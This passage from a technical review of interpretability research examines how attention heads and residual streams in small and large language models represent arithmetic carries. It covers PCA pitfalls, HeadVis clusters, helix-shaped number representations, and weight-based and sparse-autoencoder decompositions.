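The choice of operation is harder to locate. The same last-layer MLPs act as combiners for all three types of question, so something has to determine which result they use. When Quirke and colleagues replaced the full state that governs this choice just before the combiner, a subtraction produced the correct digit for the corresponding addition 96% of the time. Their attempts to get the same effect by changing a single direction all failed. They conclude that the information about carries is low-dimensional but the information that selects the operation is not. The claim about carries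 is safer, since a failed search doesn't rule out a direction that nobody tried. All of these results come from one model and one training seed.

Because of the angle between carry and borrow, plotting additions and subtractions together can mislead when studying a head in a mixed model. Suppose a head writes the same vector for "no carry" and "no borrow", and its output shifts along one axis for a carry and along a perpendicular axis for a borrow. PCA on a mixture of the two operations would show three clean groups at the corners of a right-angled triangle. These would look like a three-valued carry, even though the head holds only two-valued states. Plotting each operation separately would show two groups in each plot.

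## Projections of attention heads in large language models

An attention head in an addition model processes only sums, so if its outputs form groups, the digits are a natural explanation to check first. A head in a large language model processes many kinds of text, such as poems, computer code and dates, and its outputs may form groups because it treats them differently. A plot with three groups therefore does not necessarily reflect a variable with three values.

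### Three groups that mark three jobs

The clearest example comes from HeadVis, Anthropic's tool for inspecting heads. Luger and colleagues used it on an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to line width, because it helps count the characters since the last newline. On ordinary text, they found the head active in three situations:

- **Years.** The model splits 1776 into the tokens 1 and 776, and the head attends from 776 to 1.
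- **Split words.** The model splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
- **Newlines.** The head attends from one newline to an earlier one, which is the behaviour already known.

Each dot in a HeadVis plot is a pair of tokens, one attending to the other, whereas each dot in the plots for addition models is a head's whole output on one question. HeadVis plots only the pairs for which the head writes the longest vectors. It runs PCA separately on the queries, the keys and each pair's contribution to the output ($a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O$ in the earlier notation). Luger and colleagues coloured the dots using fixed rules about the tokens, such as a 1 followed by a three-digit number. In all three plots, the three behaviours formed separate clusters within the first few components.

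The clusters correspond to different tasks, whereas those in a carry head are alternative values of one variable. Replacing "carry" with "no carry" should therefore change the answer in a predictable way. We can't make a similar prediction about replacing a newline output with a year output, because the model would then have information about a year instead of a line width.

A variable could still exist within one of the head's jobs, and its response to years hints at one. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor their analysis of individual examples had revealed this cut-off. The PCA plots were unlikely to reveal it either, because weak attention produces short vectors, which the plots leave out. Leaving out short vectors would be a serious problem for a head that writes a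 long vector when there is a carry and almost nothing when there isn't, because the plot would omit one of its two states.

Plotting pairs of tokens is also a poor way to show carries, because a first-layer value represents only one digit. A carry could change the length of a pair's contribution but not its direction, so it is better to plot the head's whole output.

Luger and colleagues accept that a head could in principle be built to make PCA as misleading as possible, but they have found PCA a useful starting point. They were fairly confident about the head's three jobs because the clusters appeared in the queries, keys and outputs, and matched what they had seen in the text. As a more direct test, they suggest splitting the head into three heads, one for each job, and checking whether their combined output matches the original.

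### Heads that form no groups

The same method found no clusters in the head that seems to pick out content the model is about to repeat. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. Earlier work had identified this head as an "answer selection" head for multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question.

To study the head further, Luger and colleagues used "features", directions in the model's activations that a separately trained network had linked to recognisable meanings. The head matched tokens marked as relevant, such as the right answer in a quiz or the correct label for the mood of a text. The features for different kinds of relevance are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head does one job with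 many variants. If so, the plot is correct to show no clusters, but it doesn't show what the job is.

Another head is only partly understood. It was tested on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them did not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The head's query and key matrices reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities, which have an average cosine of +0.17 in the residual stream but −0.47 when the country's query is compared with the cities' keys.

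This pattern was hard to recognise in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had placed information about Zambia at that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Colouring dots by token would not have shown this reason. A deep model could similarly store a carry at a non-digit token, as happens in addition models that collect information at the equals sign.

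### Numbers on a helix

Many language models represent a short number as a single token, so they have no separate digits to add and may not need a carry. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three such models on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They found that the vector for a number *a* is close to a weighted combination of nine simple functions:

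$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix *C* holds the weights. The first function is a straight line that rises with the number, and the others are circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the units digit. Increasing the number moves along the line and around the circles at the same time, which traces a kind of helix.

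Some projections of a helix look like discrete states. With a period of 2, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so projecting onto that direction gives two separate groups. The circle with period 5 gives five groups. PCA can also produce a misleading jump. For the numbers 0 to 360 in GPT-J, the first component changed abruptly at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. If the vectors for answers have the same jump, a plot of sums of two-digit numbers would appear to show the carry out of the tens, since that carry occurs when the answer reaches 100. Running the model on single numbers, with nothing to add, would show that the jump reflects the number's length.

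To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a question with a different first number and replaced the vector at that number with a reconstruction of the vector from the original question. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the original answer. The helix and PCA reconstructions both used nine dimensions.

| Task | Full vector | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
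| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | **7.21** |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | **7.05** |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | **5.24** | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | **6.65** | 5.16 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | **1.11** |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | **4.77** | 4.56 |

*(Best layer for each method. The better of PCA and helix is in bold.)*

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the full effect, and PCA with nine components recovered 73%. The directions in which number vectors vary most are therefore not quite the ones the model uses for addition, and a two-dimensional plot would lose much more of the effect. PCA did better on three of the tasks, which suggests that number vectors have some structure that the helix doesn't capture.

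In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of how GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads mostly move numbers. Using 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads at the last token reproduced 84% of the effect of using all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly bring in the two numbers, five write out the answer, and four do some of both. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to combine the two numbers into the sum, although Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine exactly how. A plot of one of the eleven heads that bring in the numbers should therefore show numbers arranged on a line and circles, and no carry state.

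Researchers at Anthropic gave a different account in 2025. As *Modular Arithmetic* summarises it, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another produces the exact units digit. Together, these mean that no part of the model has to record whether the units column carried. In 27 + 45, the units digits 7 and 5 mean that the answer ends in 2. Numbers that end in 2 are ten apart, so any estimate between 67 and 77 is enough to identify 72.

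### Searches for the carry in large models

Kruthoff looked for signs of his small models' algorithm in three 7-billion-parameter language models. He gave each model 1,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and searched for heads with a "staircase" attention pattern, in which each digit attends to the corresponding digit in the other number. He then removed pairs of heads from the eight that showed the pattern most often, until he found a pair that mattered.

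| Model | Heads with a full or partial staircase | Accuracy | Accuracy without the chosen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 164 | 33% | 17% |
| Llemma 7B | 190 | 87% | 30% |
| Zephyr 7B | 239 | 85% | 34% or 35% (two pairs) |

The models could still respond in the usual way without these heads, so the damage was fairly specific to addition. But eight heads form 28 pairs, and a pair chosen because removing it hurts performance will show a larger effect than a typical pair. The result shows that a few heads matter for addition, but not that they hold carries.

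The evidence about carries comes from Llemma's residual stream. From around layer 15, PCA separated column sums below 10 from the rest. In later layers, especially after the MLP in layer 25, the points were grouped instead by whether a digit needed a carried 1. Kruthoff labelled the points with three values for each column, but his third value covers 9s that receive a carry, so the plot can't show whether Llemma has an "undecided" state. He calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

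PCA was less successful on Qwen3-4B, the model in which Wen and colleagues found a graded carry. The first two components explained only 9.8% and 8.2% of the variance in the final layer. They showed rough groups for the ten output digits but no visible clusters for the incoming carry. Those clusters appeared with UMAP and with a similar method, t-SNE.

Wen and colleagues attribute PCA's failure to reveal the carry to the non-linear shape of the data, but there may be a simpler reason. In their probing experiments, a linear classifier recovered the incoming carry with 96.8% accuracy, so directions that separate its values must exist. These directions probably account for little of the variance because the output digit dominates in the final layer. Running PCA only on questions with the same output digit would remove most of the variance due to that digit, and might well reveal the carry without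 UMAP.

They also probed the attention and MLP outputs separately in every layer to see where the carry enters. The sharpest gains came from attention, and the MLPs mostly followed, so heads are a sensible place to look in Qwen3-4B. However, the probes read whole attention layers and don't identify which heads are responsible.

In Llama-3, the search should probably focus on earlier layers. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that from about layer 16, three-digit addition takes place almost entirely at the last token, with little need for attention. Tokenisation may explain the difference from Qwen3-4B. Llama-3 can write a three-digit answer as one token, while Qwen3-4B writes one digit at a time and needs a new carry for each.

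The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tested the carry in two-digit addition directly, using swaps like the one that should turn 42 into 32. They searched the residual stream for directions whose replacement gave the predicted answer, and compared four ways of choosing those directions:

| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to give the predicted answer (DAS) | 35% | 65% |
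| Selected coordinates of the vector | 43% | 58% |
| Selected principal components | 44% | 56% |
| Selected features from a sparse autoencoder | 44% | 55% |

*(Share of swaps that gave the predicted answer in the best layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of candidate directions.)*

These scores are low compared with those on multiple-choice questions, where DAS found the variable for the position of the right answer with 88% accuracy in Gemma-2 and 84% in Llama-3.1. The models may have no two-valued carry, as the account based on rough size would predict, or they may spread it over several positions, so replacing a vector at one of them would not be enough. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that principal components are not unusually bad at this task if a training procedure chooses which ones to use.

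*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also reports failed attempts to control the carry by changing a learned carry subspace and by copying short stretches of the residual stream. Neither method supported a simple causal account, but the paper cautions that this doesn't mean the carry is absent.

Another of its experiments suggests looking in a different place, the text the model writes before its answer. On 100 addition problems, one version of the model answered 89% correctly when given all of its written working, but 19% when given only the first two thirds. A model that writes out its steps can put the carry in the text and read it back later. A head that copied the carry from the text would show clean groups without having computed the carry itself.

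### What small multiplication models add

Multiplication produces larger carries, so it helps test whether carries normally form a few groups. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, the carries from 0 to 30 form a ring in the residual stream. A researcher who tested only carries of 0, 10 and 20 could find three tight groups and conclude that there were three states, because the values that fill in the ring would be missing. The study did not identify the heads that move the carry.

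Bai and colleagues studied attention heads in a model that multiplies perfectly because its training began with written intermediate steps, which they gradually removed. The first-layer heads store the products of digit pairs at earlier tokens, and the second-layer heads retrieve the products needed for each answer digit. In the final layer, the even and odd digits form two parallel pentagons. A model trained in the ordinary way got less than 1% of answers right, and its final layer had no obvious pattern.

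The input format made a similar difference in the separator study. The model reached 89% accuracy with spaces between the digits and 1% without them, possibly because each space gave it a position used only to prepare the next digit. The study contrasts this with work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that pretrained language models do arithmetic with many MLP rules of thumb, each covering a range of inputs, and no part dedicated to carries. The separator study's explanation is that those models never trained on a format that gave the carry its own position. Clean carry states may therefore be rare in models trained on ordinary text, even if they add well.

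Training may also separate the groups. Wen and colleagues plotted two versions of a small addition model from Quirke and colleagues. In the version that had not finished training, bridges of points connected the groups for different digits, much as in Qwen3-4B, while in the finished version the groups were more isolated. Two versions of one model are limited evidence, but they suggest that a graded code in a large model could become discrete with more training.

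### Why a single head is harder to read

Studying a head with several functions requires both broad and narrow samples of text. If a researcher had shown the line width head only sentences about years, the plot would have contained only one of its three clusters. But sums are so rare in the full range of text that a carry would not be visible among the head's other functions. It makes sense to plot the arithmetic questions alone, then check what else the head does on other text.

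An attention head can perform several functions more easily than an MLP neuron can. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers must use other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. A head can write the output of each function to a different set of directions, which later layers can distinguish without relying on other heads. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line width head does this.

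The opposite problem is a single behaviour spread over several heads, like the borrow in the subtraction models. Luger and colleagues suspect that large models contain behaviours that make sense only when several heads are viewed together, but they have no confirmed example. For a carry, the researcher could plot the heads' summed outputs, but a large model has far too many combinations of heads to try them all.

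Some outputs also need more dimensions than a plot has. If a head's output varied equally in 64 directions, any two of them would contain only about 3% of the variance. Luger and colleagues think many behaviours may need only two to six dimensions, which researchers have interpreted before, but that some may need nearly all the dimensions a head has. The answer-selection head's behaviour could be one of these.

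The useful directions can also change with the context. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* found that the directions for digits rotate from one context to another. Directions learned in one context failed to edit digits in another, but worked again after the matching rotation was applied. A plot that pools several contexts could therefore blur a variable that is clear in each of them. Plotting each context separately, with axes fitted to that context, avoids this.

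### Splitting a head by its weights

Since a head can have several jobs, some researchers divide it into directions and study those instead. One way is to use the head's weights. The matrix $W_V W_O$, which determines what the head writes, can be broken up by singular value decomposition:

$$W_V W_O = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k^{\top} v_k$$

Each term projects the input onto one direction $u_k$, multiplies the result by a strength $\sigma_k$, and outputs it along another direction $v_k$. The input directions are orthogonal to each other, as are the output directions. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms, or 65 including its bias.

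Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small. They gave every direction a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to preserve the model's predictions while using as few directions as possible. For most components, they replaced the values along switched-off directions with values from an altered version of the input, which works like a partial swap.

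| Task | Directions removed | Same prediction as the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence with the right name | 91% | 77% |
| Give a number greater than an earlier one | 95% | 33% |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 97% | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which is hard to accept for the second task. However, many numbers are acceptable answers in that task, so the reduced model could differ from the full one and still be right.

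Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), which helps write the name. One direction had an average value of +3.5 on names and −4.4 on action words such as "went" and "gave". Another responded strongly to names, often more at the first mention than at later ones. A third was 20 to 25 times stronger on the first token of a text than on any other. The three directions appear to have separate functions, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each one causes. The two groups along the first direction are again types of word, not values of a variable.

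For a carry, the advantage over PCA is that the axes come from the weights and don't depend on the mix of questions. A rare undecided state can't lose its axis just because the sample contains few 9s. But the axes have no particular reason to line up with the states. Take the invented head that writes (−1, 0) for no carry, (0, 1) for undecided and (1, 0) for carry, and measure its output along two different pairs of axes:

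| Axis | No carry | Undecided | Carry | What it appears to encode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | −1 | 0 | 1 | A three-valued carry |
| Vertical | 0 | 1 | 0 | "Sum is exactly 9" |
| Diagonal, rising | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | "Sum is 9 or more" |
| Diagonal, falling | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | "Sum is 10 or more" |

A researcher who examined the diagonal axes one at a time would find two binary variables and no undecided state. Using the other pair of axes, the researcher would find what seemed to be a three-valued carry and a separate detector for 9s in the same head. The three groups appear only in the plane containing both axes, so the researcher has to plot the directions together before counting states.

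### Sparse autoencoders and a three-valued carry

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from data. It approximates each vector *h* as a fixed vector plus a few directions chosen from a large learned set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0, \text{ with most } f_i = 0$$

Researchers often analyse the combined output of all the heads in a layer. This has an advantage over plotting one head because, as Luger and colleagues point out, a behaviour spread over several heads still adds up to one direction in the combined output. The analysis can also separate a single head's functions into different features.

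For the invented head, the autoencoder could learn one feature for each state, or it could use *b* for "no carry" and learn features for only the other two. If the three states lay on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1 instead, a single feature could represent all of them by being off, half on or fully on. Researchers often interpret a feature by reading the examples that activate it most strongly. Here those would all be carries, so the feature would look two-valued. A histogram of its strength over all the questions would reveal the third state.

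An autoencoder may not learn a feature for a rare state. Its training minimizes average error, and an undecided carry hardly affects the average when most of the text contains no sums. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, features from publicly available autoencoders were no better than principal components at locating the carry. Training an autoencoder on arithmetic, with equal numbers of questions for each state, would make it more likely to learn a feature for the undecided carry.

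*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) argues that attention outputs are concentrated in relatively few dimensions, and that this is a challenge for methods that learn sparse features. The same concentration makes PCA easier to use, so PCA and sparse feature methods may suit different heads.

Newer methods also try to explain the attention that produces an output. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) presents one such method, low-rank sparse attention, which replaces a layer's heads with many simpler ones that each write along a single direction. Luger and colleagues argue that this design can separate unrelated jobs but also breaks up a single job that needs several output directions, such as copying. Three carry states at the corners of a triangle need two directions, so the method might divide them between two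 of the simpler heads.

The small addition models would be good for testing these methods. For a head such as P9.L0.H1, researchers already have the three-group plot and know which digit pairs belong in each group. They could check whether a decomposition keeps the groups intact, splits them into binary features or loses the pairs that sum to 9 before relying on it in a model where the correct grouping is unknown.
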